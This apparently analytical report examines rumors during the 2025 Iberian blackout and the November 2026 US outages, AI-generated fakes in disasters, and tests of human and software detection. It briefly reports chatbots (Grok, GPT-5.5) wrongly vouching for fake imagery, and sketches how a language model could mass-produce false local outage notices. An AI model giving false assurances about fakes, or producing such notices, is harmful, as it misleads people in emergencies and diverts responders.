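A manual check of 100 flagged comments confirmed 86. Applying that rate to the whole set would lower the figure to about 40 percent, but the study reports no similar check of unflagged comments, so the number the model missed is unknown. The model also had to judge claims about the cause of the blackout before investigators had found it. Its political labels give some reason to doubt its accuracy. It classed 25 percent of comments as left-leaning and 3 percent as right-leaning, although Spain had a left-wing government and the most common complaint was about political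 failure.

Video commenters are also a poor sample of people in a blackout, so the CIS telephone survey of Spanish adults is the better guide to what people in Spain thought that week. In that survey, 26.6 percent of respondents suspected a deliberate cause such as a cyberattack, according to the YouTube study. Among comments that named a cause, 7 percent blamed an outside attack or threat.

### The poll behind the 70 percent

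CAAD's *Iberian Blackout Polling* reports that 70 percent of Spaniards and 60 percent of Britons believed at least one false account of the blackout. CAAD surveyed 1,200 people in each country through the online platform Pollfish on 15 July 2025, and weighted the answers by age, gender, education and past vote. Respondents saw a list of possible causes and could tick as many as they liked.

| Cause ticked | Spain | United Kingdom | CAAD's verdict |
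|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough capacity to control voltage | 43% | 30% | True |
| Over-reliance on renewable energy | 36% | 22% | False |
| Government test of population control | 14% | 6% | False |
| Rare atmospheric phenomenon | 7% | 20% | False |
| Don't know | 8% | about a third | |

Between 10 and 20 percent of respondents in each country also selected a cyberattack or a grid experiment gone wrong as a cause. CAAD counted both explanations as false.

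The renewables answer is the hardest to classify, because whether Spain relied on renewables too much is partly a matter of opinion, and the panel would not publish even its factual findings until October. A respondent who had read that solar plants did not help to control the voltage might tick both this answer and the correct one, and CAAD would count her as believing a falsehood. The coding is defensible, since ENTSO-E's president later rejected the idea that renewables were the problem, but it puts a contestable judgment about energy policy in the same category as the claim of a secret test of population control.

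The published figures allow a partial correction. If 70 percent of Spaniards ticked at least one false cause and 36 percent ticked renewables, at least 34 percent ticked a false cause other than renewables. The same subtraction gives at least 38 percent for Britain. Both shares are substantial. However, the list had at least five false causes and one true one, so a respondent who was guessing would usually pick a false one. Ticking a box in July also doesn't show that someone believed the claim in April, when it might have affected what they did.

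Britons were nearly three times as likely as Spaniards to choose the atmospheric phenomenon in the poll. This may be because they still had electricity and could read the news all afternoon, including the uncorrected BBC and Sky articles, but the poll didn't ask where people had heard the claim.

### What cheap synthetic media might have changed

If the forger had added a convincing video of von der Leyen at a lectern, it would probably have persuaded more onlookers during the hour and a half before the Commission's denial. But reporters in Brussels would have known there had been no press conference, and people in the affected area were steadily losing the means to watch video. Text was better suited to a blackout because anyone could read it aloud.

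Fake audio could have made more difference. About six in ten Spanish adults listened to radio news that day. If someone had imitated a REN engineer's voice giving the warning about a week without power, stations that were struggling to reach anyone by phone might have broadcast it. REN would then have had to persuade listeners that the voice was not its engineer's, which is harder than denying that it wrote an unsigned paragraph.

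AI could also have multiplied local rumors. The rumors that fact-checkers recorded were mostly about the cause of the blackout and applied to the whole peninsula. With a language model, one person could have produced hundreds of false notices that afternoon, each naming a town, its water company and the hour when the taps would run dry. A single denial from Madrid would not have answered them all, though the failing networks would have stopped many of the notices from getting through.

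The argument over renewables would probably have gone much the same way, because the people making it could point to a recent news story about green power and a real blackout, and there was no official explanation for months.

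## Rumors in the American outages of November 2026

In the United States in November 2026, people passed on predictions of a blackout that never came, whereas most of the rumors in Spain and Portugal tried to explain a blackout that had already happened. Americans had electricity throughout, but within five days they had seen email, air travel and banking fail one after another.

### The failures

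*Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) report what failed and the cause each organization gave.

| Date | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 November | Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed worldwide | A software bug from July, heavier network traffic and reduced server capacity |
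| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide | A flood of data destabilized old equipment; a contractor was upgrading a router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's online banking and payments faltered for hours | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple services and the National Security Agency's internal network had problems | Separate technical issues |
| 17 November, 2:20 p.m. Eastern | Radio and television stations carried a test of the Emergency Alert System | Planned, and announced on 17 September |

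The ground stop was the second nationwide one since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Edwards reports in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* that it lasted more than four hours. Mullick (2026) reports in *Digital apocalypse fears grip US as technology outages fuel conspiracy theories* that the fault affected 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centers and that airlines canceled about 12,500 flights that day, not all of them because of the ground stop.

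The banking trouble was mostly at Chase, but it looked wider because customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank also reported delays on transactions involving Chase. Bank of America and U.S. Bank said their own systems were working normally.

Random events often come in clusters, so three large failures in five days can be unrelated even if they feel connected. Suppose that unrelated failures big enough to make national news happen at random, once a month on average. Three would then fall within four days of one another about once every ten years. At two failures a month, this would happen about every year and a half. These rates are invented, but they show that the frequency of such clusters depends on which failures people count, and by 17 November people were counting more of them.

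Failures can also have something in common without anyone coordinating them. Old equipment and faulty software are weaknesses in many organizations at once.

### Where the date and the number came from

The predicted blackout was to start on 17 November and last 90 days. In *Nov. 17 blackout rumor, fact-checked*, Platt (2026) traced both details to real government plans.

The alert test was scheduled for that date. Federal rules require a nationwide test at least once every three years, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had announced this one eight weeks before Microsoft's services failed.

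The 90-day figure in the blackout rumor came from the Pentagon. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced FORTRESS, a program to help major military bases keep working when electricity or supply chains fail. According to Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post on Truth Social Urging People to 'Stock Up'* (2026), Fox News Digital reported on 25 October that the Pentagon was considering making major domestic bases able to run essential operations on their own for at least 90 days. The next day a Substack user presented this proposed standard as a forecast of outages, writing that the Pentagon was preparing for "rolling 90 day blackouts".

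The figure "90 days" stayed the same as people repeated it, unlike the numbers that Caplow's soldiers garbled, but its meaning changed, probably because it is easy to copy without the explanation of what it measures.

Talk of a 90-day blackout began before the outages, since the Substack post appeared more than two weeks before the Microsoft outage. The outages looked like confirmation to people who had already heard it. This was improvised news in Shibutani's sense, except that people were working out what would happen next as well as what had just happened.

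The rumor circulated in several versions. Newsroom America reported on a Spanish-language TikTok post claiming that the blackout had already begun. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an anonymous account, Whale News Daily, which warned that the internet and the banking system would shut down on 17 November and that people would wake up to empty bank accounts. Fact-checkers at France 24 found short videos in French and Russian that spread similar warnings. The speaker in a Facebook reel with more than 57,000 likes predicted an electromagnetic pulse, a grid shutdown or an AI takeover. Most versions shared the same date, but they varied enough that someone who found one silly could still take another seriously.

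Some of the alarming news that week came from established news outlets. On 16 November, CNN reported US intelligence that Iran was developing plans for a possible radiological or chemical attack on senior officials in Washington. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the next day that he did not believe there was an imminent threat, and Iran denied the allegations. The report was unrelated to routers or bank software, but it gave people another reason to expect the worst.

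### Two fakes in Trump's name

On 14 November a TikTok account posted a video in which President Trump appears to say, from the White House press briefing room, that a 90-day blackout will happen before the end of the year. Briceño found the original footage, which came from a 9 November news conference. Trump talked about the former chief executive of Nvidia and the war with Iran, among other subjects, but did not announce a blackout.

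The video is therefore an altered version of a genuine recording. Briceño calls it "manipulated", which doesn't establish whether the maker used AI. The maker could easily have produced the sentence with a cloned voice, but could also have spliced together words from real speeches or used an impersonator, so "altered" is a safer description than "AI-generated".

The account that used the clip to promote cryptocurrency had posted other manipulated videos of Trump. The fact-checking site Snopes found similar clips on Facebook and Instagram, with claims that cryptocurrency would make people money during the blackout. The pitch could work on anyone who feared losing access to a bank, although people trade cryptocurrency over the internet and a 90-day power cut would probably make that difficult. Whale News Daily also urged its readers to hold cryptocurrency, but didn't use a video of Trump.

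The second fake was only text. Also on 14 November, an X account shared what looked like a post by Trump on his social network, Truth Social, telling Americans to stock up on 90 days of food and water, withdraw their cash from the bank and prepare for internet and phone outages. Lead Stories searched Trump's account and a website that archives his posts, and found no such post.

The advice about cash could have done the most harm. The post appeared on a Saturday, and Chase's systems had trouble the following Monday, which someone who had seen the post might have taken as proof that it was right. Mullick and Lichtenberg describe delayed payments and trouble with online accounts, but not crowds withdrawing money. Chase said customers could still access their accounts and funds, and their phones were working, so they could read the statement.

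### Officials offer their own theories

FEMA answered the rumor in a short Facebook message that included only what it could vouch for. The agency explained that it had scheduled the test in advance and that "there is no secret emergency happening here".

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was less consistent. By the afternoon of 16 November he had told Fox News that Americans did not need to stockpile for widespread disruptions to power, water and food. That night, a few hours before the predicted blackout, he told the Fox host Sean Hannity that he was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack and that the incidents were "all individually unrelated", but in the same interview he suggested a possible link between them.

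Mullin had asked "one guy in the tech industry", whom he would not name, what could be causing the outages. The man blamed "SI", short for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. In his theory, programs that write and repair code work faster than older systems can handle, and each change sets off others. Mullin compared this to changing one thing in a house and finding that everything else starts to change. He said the theory "kind of makes sense to me" (Tangermann, 2026, *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*).

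News outlets stated the claim with more certainty as they repeated it. The contact had offered an opinion, and Mullin had found it plausible. Edwards wrote that AI could be responsible. In Tangermann's headline, Mullin said that the outages were linked to AI. Fortune ran Lichtenberg's article under a headline about the White House starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI", though Lichtenberg reported that the FAA, Microsoft and Chase had all given other explanations. The Kellogg researchers found that ordinary people also express less doubt when they pass on rumors.

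Many people suspected that AI had caused the ground stop, because the FAA had introduced an AI tool for routing aircraft only days earlier. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy maintained that it had not, and over the weekend he had accused L3Harris, the contractor working on the FAA's network, of "incompetence". But the FAA and L3Harris were still investigating the root cause, so Duffy's account was also premature.

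The rumor Mullin passed on from his contact was unconfirmed, but it may turn out to be partly right, because AI systems that write code can introduce bugs just as human programmers can. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of AI, told Lichtenberg that he had the same intuition and doubted that anyone had fully investigated the incidents. Microsoft, however, said that AI agents had not caused its outage.

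Repeating it on national television was still a mistake. Hannity's viewers couldn't ask who the man was or how he knew, as they could have if a neighbor had passed on his claim, and they were hearing it from the secretary of homeland security. Some of the rumors already included an AI takeover, and people who believed them could now quote a cabinet member, as believers in a Russian cyberattack could in Portugal in 2025. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, discussed the same possibility more carefully. He listed AI, ordinary software bugs and old equipment as possible causes and asked for facts first.

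Officials were also unclear about what households should do. Vice President JD Vance told Fox News that when friends asked him whether to build a bunker or stock up on food and water, he said no. He then told the network that "you have to be prepared for everything". Britain's Be Ready campaign, launched on 22 October, had asked households to keep enough supplies for three days. An American who had heard all this would not know whether to store three days of water or none. Watford reports that the foreign advice added to the confusion.

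### Evidence of stockpiling

Some Americans stocked up, although the sales figures don't establish why. The chief executive of Survival Frog, a retailer of emergency food and equipment, told Lotz (2026), in *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream*, that sales between 27 October and 16 November were 450 percent higher than in earlier weeks. Most of the recent buyers were new customers. He attributed the increase to British and European advice to keep three days of supplies, and to the Pentagon plan. This is one specialist retailer's account of its own sales, and a small retailer can grow several times over without much change in the country as a whole.

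Larger chains noticed something too. Walmart's shoppers bought propane, bottled water and camping gear, according to Mion (2026), in *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages*, and CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* adds canned goods and generators. At Costco, the investment firm Mizuho Securities saw "panic-buying" in response to the outages, as reported in WWAYTV3's *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages* (2026). (This was hurried buying, not panic.)

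NewsRadio WFLA's *Tech Outages Spur Panic Buying At Costco* (2026) puts the rise in Costco's sales at 11 to 12 percent in late October, with the trend continuing into November. The outages began on 12 November, so they can't have started the rise, though they may have prolonged it. The rise began around the time of the British campaign and the report on the Pentagon's plan.

Shoppers in mid-November had several reasons to buy: official advice abroad, a war, real outages and a false prediction about 17 November. Daily sales figures would help to separate these reasons. If people bought because they believed the prediction, sales should have climbed in the days before that date and dropped soon afterward. Steady buying through the end of the month would suggest a more general worry. Sales totals for several weeks can't distinguish between these two patterns.

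Survival Frog's customers bought radios, battery packs and canned meat, which may prove useful in a real blackout whatever prompted the purchases. Emptying a savings account or buying cryptocurrency from a stranger would be much harder to undo.

Online attention is a weaker guide to belief than shopping is. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami who studies conspiracy theories, cautioned Watford against treating viral posts as evidence of a wider shift in belief. "Your average conspiracy theory dies on the vine," he said. If each of the Facebook reel's 57,000 likes had come from a different American adult who believed it, those believers would have made up about one in 4,700 American adults. Many more people presumably watched the reel without reacting, and nobody knows what they thought of it.

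### Predictions with a date

A prediction for a set date is harder to test than a rumor about an outage in progress. If someone hears that the power will fail on Tuesday, working lights on Sunday don't disprove it, and any fault before then can look like an early sign. The date also gives people a deadline, which helps anyone trying to sell them something.

The November rumor had recent predecessors. *It is false that a 9-day global blackout will occur*, a fact-check by the Brazilian site Boatos.org, examined messages in several languages announcing a nine-day blackout from 18 July 2026. The messages connected it to Agenda 2030, the United Nations development plan, and claimed that governments would give no warning because secrecy was part of the protocol, so official silence counted as support for the claim. The fact-checkers noted that countries and regions run their own power grids, so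 no single switch controls them all.

The same site had also debunked a supposed NASA warning of a blackout in March 2026, a prediction of a two-minute global blackout in August 2026, and an older story that a three-day blackout had started in Europe. The basic story stayed the same, but the length of the blackout and the authority cited changed.

The global blackout predicted for 18 July did not happen, and by November another date was circulating. It is unclear how many people followed both predictions. Someone who first saw the prediction in November would have seen a new date, a new duration and a real Pentagon plan, with no reminder that a similar prediction had failed four months earlier.

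On 17 November, the alert test interrupted radio and television programs for about a minute. FEMA did not send it to mobile phones, and the 90-day blackout did not follow. The next day, Wilkins expected believers to push back the date. Some versions of the rumor already allowed for a later one. The altered Trump video put the blackout sometime before the end of the year, the forged National Grid notice in Britain named 19 November, and chatbots have produced a date in 2027.

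Uscinski describes a recurring cycle in which a major event sets off conspiracy theories, they attract attention and fade, and another event starts it again. Repeated false alarms could still have a lasting effect. According to Watford, some emergency managers warn that they undermine trust in official warnings. That is a serious concern when officials raise the alarm themselves, but this alarm came from TikTok and X, and FEMA had correctly said that there was no emergency. People who remember the episode might therefore trust FEMA a little more next time.

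## AI-made fakes in other emergencies

Fact-checkers found little content about the Iberian and American outages that was clearly made with AI. Wildfires, floods and bridge collapses have led to many more AI fakes, which spread mostly among people who still had electricity. Two research teams have counted some of these fakes.

### Two counts

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 items (66 videos and 46 images) that the British charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. Twenty-two had at least a million views. Politics came up in 71 items. Only 15, an average of one a month, concerned accidents, disasters or emergencies.

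Some of the 112 may not be AI fakes. The fact-checkers were certain about AI's role in 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. In the rest, they called it likely or possible, or did not assess the likelihood.

The researchers then judged each item's potential for harm. They asked whether it gave people a substantially false picture, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people could act on it and might want to. They also required earlier research linking similar claims to similar effects.

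| Judgment | Items |
|---|---|
| Real potential for harm | 46 |
| Little or none: too few people believed it | 24 |
| Little or none: the subject was inconsequential | 19 |
| Little or none: only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
| Little or none: believers could not act on it or had no reason to | 6 |

These are judgments about the harm an item could do, whether or not it did any. View counts were a poor guide to potential harm. More than half of the items with at least a million views were judged to have little or no potential for harm, including a fake view of Hurricane Melissa from above. A fake video of a Conservative politician defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views, but the supposed defection came up in Parliament.

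The second count, by Elhosary, Issaka and colleagues (2026) in *Communicating the Crisis or Misinforming the Public?*, covers 83 posts on X with AI visuals of a single disaster, the Southern California wildfires of January 2025. In 23 of them, somebody had added flames or other elements to a real scene. The most common subject, in 17 posts, was public panic or unrest. Field researchers rarely see panic in real disasters, so these pictures could strengthen many officials' mistaken belief that it is common.

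The researchers judged from the captions that 35 posts were meant to illustrate the disaster and 30 to mislead. About 81 percent of the 8,300 comments they read treated the visuals as misinformation. The share of viewers who recognized the fakes may be different, because the researchers read only the first hundred comments under each post, and someone who spots a fake may be more likely to comment than someone who is fooled. Some commenters learned from other people's replies that the visuals were fake.

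The study's engagement figures also don't match its post count. Dividing the total likes, comments and reposts by their averages gives 92 posts each time, not 83. The claim that AI visuals complicated the emergency response comes from news reports, and the researchers did not test it.

### Why fact-checks are not a sample

Both counts start from what fact-checkers chose to publish. Full Fact looks for claims that are widely shared, could affect people's lives or make useful examples, and it also checks claims flagged by Facebook and Instagram users. It often drops investigations that reach no clear answer. The wildfire study searched 36 English-language fact-checking organizations, found AI visuals of the fires at only ten, and then looked for the posts on one platform.

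This selection can distort the result a great deal. AI featured, or may have featured, in 24 percent of Full Fact's checks. Suppose AI fakes are really 5 percent of all false posts, but fact-checkers are six times as likely to pick one as any other false post. AI's share of their files would be

(0.05 × 6) / (0.05 × 6 + 0.95) = 24%

If fact-checkers were half as likely to pick an AI fake as another false post, perhaps because the use of AI is hard to prove, the same 24 percent would mean that AI fakes made up about 39 percent of false posts. The published figure doesn't show which of these cases applies.

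A year earlier, AI's share would have been 8 percent. Better detection explains some of the increase, since Full Fact can now check for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google and some other companies put in AI-generated pictures. But SynthID was needed to find the watermark in only 13 of the 112 items, and without those AI's share would still be above 20 percent. AI fakes almost certainly make up more of Full Fact's work than before, although this does not establish that Britons see more falsehoods in total.

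### Wrong beliefs

A fake can leave people with a wrong belief, take responders away from real work, or lead someone to close a road or railway as a precaution. Wrong beliefs are the most common of these harms and often matter least. *AI-Generated Video of Norway Bridge Collapse Reaches Millions Online* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that a fake video of a cruise ship destroying a new bridge in Norway drew millions of views in December 2025. Someone in Texas who was fooled by it would have had no reason to act on it.

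The same kind of video matters more to people who are about to use the bridge. On 26 April 2026, just before China's May Day holiday, a video showed the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie, in Hunan, breaking and visitors falling from it. 视界网's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026), a republished police account, describes many people phoning the site to ask whether the bridge had collapsed. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) calls the reaction "public panic", but phoning the site is closer to the opposite of panic. The callers were checking with the best available source before they traveled, which many of them could not have done in a blackout.

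AI-made fakes sometimes depict events that really happened. On 2 February 2026, a bridge under construction in Jiangsu province collapsed, killing five people. A video supposedly showing the collapse appeared the next day. Annie Lab's *False* (2026), a fact-check, concludes that somebody had probably generated it from a photograph of the construction work. A local television station in Inner Mongolia used the video in a news segment and later deleted its post. The video could have misled viewers about how the bridge fell.

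Labeling a video as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent a false belief. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Chinese report that police detained a person for six days over a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post was labeled as AI-generated. A viewer could read such a label and still think the video illustrated a real accident. The label is also lost when one neighbor tells another that a bridge is down, and people would increasingly get news by word of mouth in a long outage. People cannot rely on chatbots to identify fakes either. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) reports that Grok told users an AI image of a train attack appeared genuine.

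### Diverted responders

There is less evidence that AI fakes have kept responders from urgent work. Staff at Zhangjiajie had to answer calls about an accident that never happened, and Portugal's cybersecurity center had to answer questions about an invented attack. Neither account gives the hours lost or identifies anyone who waited longer for help.

The number of false reports would matter more than the realism of any one of them, because each fake picture would only need to be convincing enough for a dispatcher to send a crew. Suppose an electricity company has ten repair crews working around the clock, or 240 crew-hours a day, and each false report of a burning substation takes one crew two hours to check. One report would take up less than 1 percent of that time. Fifty would take up 100 hours, or about 42 percent, leaving people without power for longer. These figures are invented, and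 nobody has recorded so many AI fakes during an outage.

### Closures as a precaution

The best-documented case of disrupted infrastructure comes from Lancaster, in northwest England. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook the area. It caused no reported damage, but a picture spread on social media showing a railway bridge with a partly collapsed wall and rubble on the ground.

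Network Rail, which owns and runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that 32 passenger and freight services were delayed. Network Rail complained of an unnecessary cost to taxpayers and extra work for its frontline teams, but did not say how much money was lost. The line had fully reopened by 2 a.m., according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025). If the picture had circulated at 8 a.m. on a weekday, it would probably have delayed far more people.

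Vehicles struck Network Rail's bridges 1,706 times in 2025/26, according to the company's *Mind the height* (2026). The delays, cancellations and repairs cost about £13.25 million, or about £7,800 a strike. If a hoax cost as much as an average strike, one hoax a week for a year would cost about 3 percent as much as all the strikes did.

Stopping the trains was reasonable even if staff doubted the picture. Let p be the chance that the damage is real, C the cost of a stop and D the cost of running a train onto a broken bridge. A stop is worthwhile when

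p × D > C, or p > C/D

If a stop costs £8,000 and an accident would cost £80 million (an invented figure), staff should stop the trains whenever the chance of real damage is above one in 10,000. Few people could look at a picture after an earthquake and be that sure it was fake. A railway can't avoid these closures just by becoming more skeptical, but it can make them shorter.

In *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, the British minister Hendy (2025) explains that Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Staff stop trains and send someone to inspect, while colleagues check cameras, structural sensors and drivers' reports. An ordinary phone call might therefore have had the same effect, so it is uncertain how much the picture added. In a power cut, some of the cameras and sensors might not work, and the line would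 stay closed until somebody reached the bridge.

*When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a note from the law firm CMS, points out that it is also unsettled who should pay for such a closure.

### AI fakes and old footage

Recycled footage is still a common alternative to AI-made fakes. Thompson (2025), in *Fact Check*, found that when the Hongqi bridge in southwest China collapsed in November 2025, people shared photographs of other bridges as pictures of it. The photographs were real, so they had none of the odd details that give away an AI image.

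中国互联网联合辟谣平台's *公交车从南沙大桥上冲出”系AI生成的假视频* (2026), a bulletin from China's official rumor-debunking service, describes three rumor cases that police publicized after a mountainside collapsed onto apartment buildings in Pengshui, Chongqing, on 17 July 2026. One man posted real rescue footage and called the disaster an earthquake. Another changed the caption to place the disaster in Xipeng, a different part of Chongqing. Two people repeated hearsay that a fireworks warehouse had exploded. The bulletin doesn't mention AI in any of these cases. Police chose them as examples, so they don't show how common AI was in the other rumors, but the false caption could have alarmed people in Xipeng as much as a generated video.

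The same bulletin includes an AI-generated video of a bus falling off the Nansha Bridge in Guangdong. The lettering on the bridge was misshapen, and the corner of the video had a watermark with the name of the AI tool Doubao. Both were signs of AI generation that a captioned photograph of a real crash would not have had.

AI is more useful when no suitable footage exists. The Lancaster bridge had never been in ruins, so there was no old picture of it in that state to reuse, and local railway staff could easily have rejected a picture of another broken viaduct. AI can also show a moment that no camera caught, as it probably did in Jiangsu, or give an existing video a new ending, as it did by adding an invented power failure to the video of the quarreling electrician. In an outage, AI would therefore be most useful for supporting local claims, such as a fire at a particular substation.

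### Profit, mischief and state campaigns

The known motives are mostly commercial. Chinese police say that the maker of the Zhangjiajie video wanted followers, as did a man who used AI to write a false article about tourists trapped for an hour when a cliffside elevator broke down at the same resort. In June 2026 a woman read that a little plaster had fallen in a Shanghai metro station and generated a video of a large ceiling collapse to attract traffic, according to 红网's *警方辟谣上海地铁顶部大面积坠落* (2026), a Chinese news report. These accounts come from police and concern people they caught, so they may not reflect the motives of makers who hid their identities.

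The person who makes a fake and the person who posts it can have different motives. *四川乐山五通桥一处楼房垮掉？* (杜, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a blogger in Sichuan posted an AI picture of a collapsed building to gain traffic, and that the blogger's daughter had made it. The daughter may only have been playing.

PetaPixel blames a "prankster" for the Lancaster picture, which is a plausible guess. But two weeks later, CMS described the picture's origin as unverified and noted that no formal investigation had opened. The use of AI was also only suspected.

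State campaigns are harder to establish. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) exposes a November 2026 AI video that appeared to show damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, after a Ukrainian drone attack. Both governments have reasons to care what people believe about the bridge, but someone who wanted clicks could also have made the video. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues think teams working for money made some of the partisan political videos in their collection. The Pravda and Matryoshka posts about the Iberian blackout are better evidence of a campaign because investigators could connect them to networks with a record of such campaigns.

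### More numerous, more convincing or cheaper

The clearest change is in cost. Wu and colleagues describe services that produce images quickly at low prices, and free models that people can run on their own computers. They caution that prices indicate what people could make but don't measure misuse. The Shanghai case suggests that a fake can take little effort, since the video appeared a day after the plaster fell and its maker did not live in the city.

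Because these videos cost little to make, it is also easy to repeat a format that works. The British collection includes many videos with similar scripts, backgrounds and voices announcing new fines or charges, such as a £750 fine for heating a home after 9 p.m. and a £300 charge for using too much electricity after that time.

It is harder to say whether the fakes have become more convincing. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that obvious errors, such as extra limbs, are less common than they were three years ago, but visual or audio glitches still helped fact-checkers in 68 of the 112 cases. People can also spread a fake without finding it convincing. After floods in Nepal in August 2026, an account on X posted an AI video of a collapsing bridge with a caption that began by wondering whether it was real, as Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, records. (Whether viewers can tell when they try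 is a question for controlled tests.)

AI fakes have probably become more numerous, given the growth in Full Fact's files and how much cheaper fakes have become to make. There is no comparable evidence that falsehoods as a whole have increased, and some AI fakes replace old photographs or typed rumors that people would otherwise have shared. The Lancaster picture looks more like an addition, since it had to show damage to a particular bridge within hours of an earthquake. A skilled photo editor could have made it 20 years ago, but few in Lancashire would have been available that night and had a reason to do it.

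## Tests of whether people and software can spot fakes

In controlled tests, people fail to recognize many of the newest AI videos as fake, and most detection software does little better than guessing. Both also mistake genuine material for fakes, which matters a great deal in an emergency, when most posts are real.

### Videos of crises

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested people and software on clips of wars, natural disasters, infrastructure failures and other crises. They gave nine video generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips, along with a written description. Safety filters blocked some requests, but the generators produced 16,056 fakes, each beginning with a real image of the event. Someone could similarly photograph a real substation during an outage and generate a video of it burning.

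Twenty reviewers watched the clips without sound and labeled each one real, generated or uncertain.

| Clips | Called real | Uncertain | Called generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 71.9% | 5.3% | 22.8% |
| Generated, all nine generators | 33.9% | 5.8% | 60.3% |
| Generated by Kling | 47.7% | 7.3% | 45.1% |
| Generated by Seedance 2.0 | 51.9% | 7.4% | 40.7% |

The reviewers called generated clips fake far more often than they called real clips fake, so they were not just guessing. But they mistook clips from the best commercial generators for real ones about half the time, and for 633 of the fakes, all five people who judged the clip thought it was real.

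Software did worse. A common score for a detector is how often it rates a fake as more suspicious than a real clip, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Seven established detectors had scored between 68 and 99 percent on earlier collections of videos. On the crisis clips, they averaged between 44 and 57 percent, depending on the generator. When set to flag no more than 5 percent of real clips, the detectors caught fewer than 8 percent of the fakes.

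General-purpose AI models also performed poorly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of those tested, with about 63 percent accuracy when real and generated clips were weighted equally. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labeled almost every clip real and caught fewer than 5 percent of the fakes. Newer models may do better, but a model that rarely flags anything could reassure a worried user that a fake is real.

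Skyra, a model trained to spot AI video, scored higher, at about 69 percent, but partly by using the time labels attached to the frames. It probably learned to do this because clips ending at exactly five seconds were often fake in its training data. When the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its accuracy fell to about 55 percent.

People rarely receive a video in its original form, so Liang and colleagues also imitated what happens when a clip passes from one platform to another. They re-encoded 150 real clips and the matching fakes, halved their width and height, cut them to eight frames a second and added a news badge. On average, the specially trained detectors caught 46 percent of the fakes in the original files, 30 percent after re-encoding alone, and 1.4 percent after all four changes. Adding only the badge to the re-encoded clips lowered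 the average detection rate from 30 to 14 percent.

In an outage, slow connections would favor small, heavily compressed files, so the copies most likely to reach the affected area may be the hardest for software to check. The researchers did not test whether compression also makes fakes harder for people to spot.

### Speakers, pictures and voices

Someone spreading a false restoration time might fake an official statement. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested videos of a single person speaking, with fakes from seven recent generators. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged muted five-second clips, half of them fake. They correctly identified 52.6 percent of the new AI videos as fake, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two older collections.

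The volunteers could often tell some difference between real and fake videos, since they called only 24 percent of the real ones fake. The researchers' description of 52.6 percent as close to chance is therefore too harsh. But when the generator LTX 2.3 started from a frame of a real video, the volunteers called 25.2 percent of its clips fake, almost the same rate as for real videos. Detection software identified that generator's clips more easily than most, so a video that fools people does not necessarily fool a program.

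Detectors can also improve with newer training data. When Shykula and colleagues retrained one on fakes from a recent generator, it scored at least 93 percent on videos from three commercial generators absent from its training data. Training it on fakes from a different generator slightly lowered its average score. An emergency agency therefore can't assume that a detector will work just because its maker has updated it.

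In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies of how well people recognize AI-generated text, images and voices. People generally did best with voices and worst with text. All three voice results were clearly better than chance, as were three of the seven image results and two of the 24 text results. In one image study, participants recognized 63.7 percent of AI pictures overall but only 29 percent of those from the generator FLUX.1-dev.

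The review probably slightly understates how well people spot fakes. Several studies had fewer than ten judges, and Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of judges, although each could assess many items. With so few judges, the margin is wide, so even a good average may not count as clearly better than chance.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a less reassuring study, in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. Both findings can be true, since people may notice something artificial in a recording when asked to look for it and still recognize the voice as their sister's. A fake engineer on the radio would fool people more easily because few listeners know what the real engineer sounds like.

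### Short disaster posts

Written posts give a detector less to work with. For Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, the starting point was 3,000 human posts about nine disasters. They made three more versions of each, as with this post about an earthquake in Mexico:

- The original said that the number of victims had "grown up to 319".
- An AI proofreader changed this to "grown to 319" and left the rest almost untouched.
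- An AI model wrote a new post from a list of the facts: "At least 319 people were killed by Mexico's earthquake, officials say".
- The AI post then gained an emotional opening, "A worrying development".

The new post credits officials, whom the original did not mention, so a reader might trust the number more even though the AI model had no new evidence for it.

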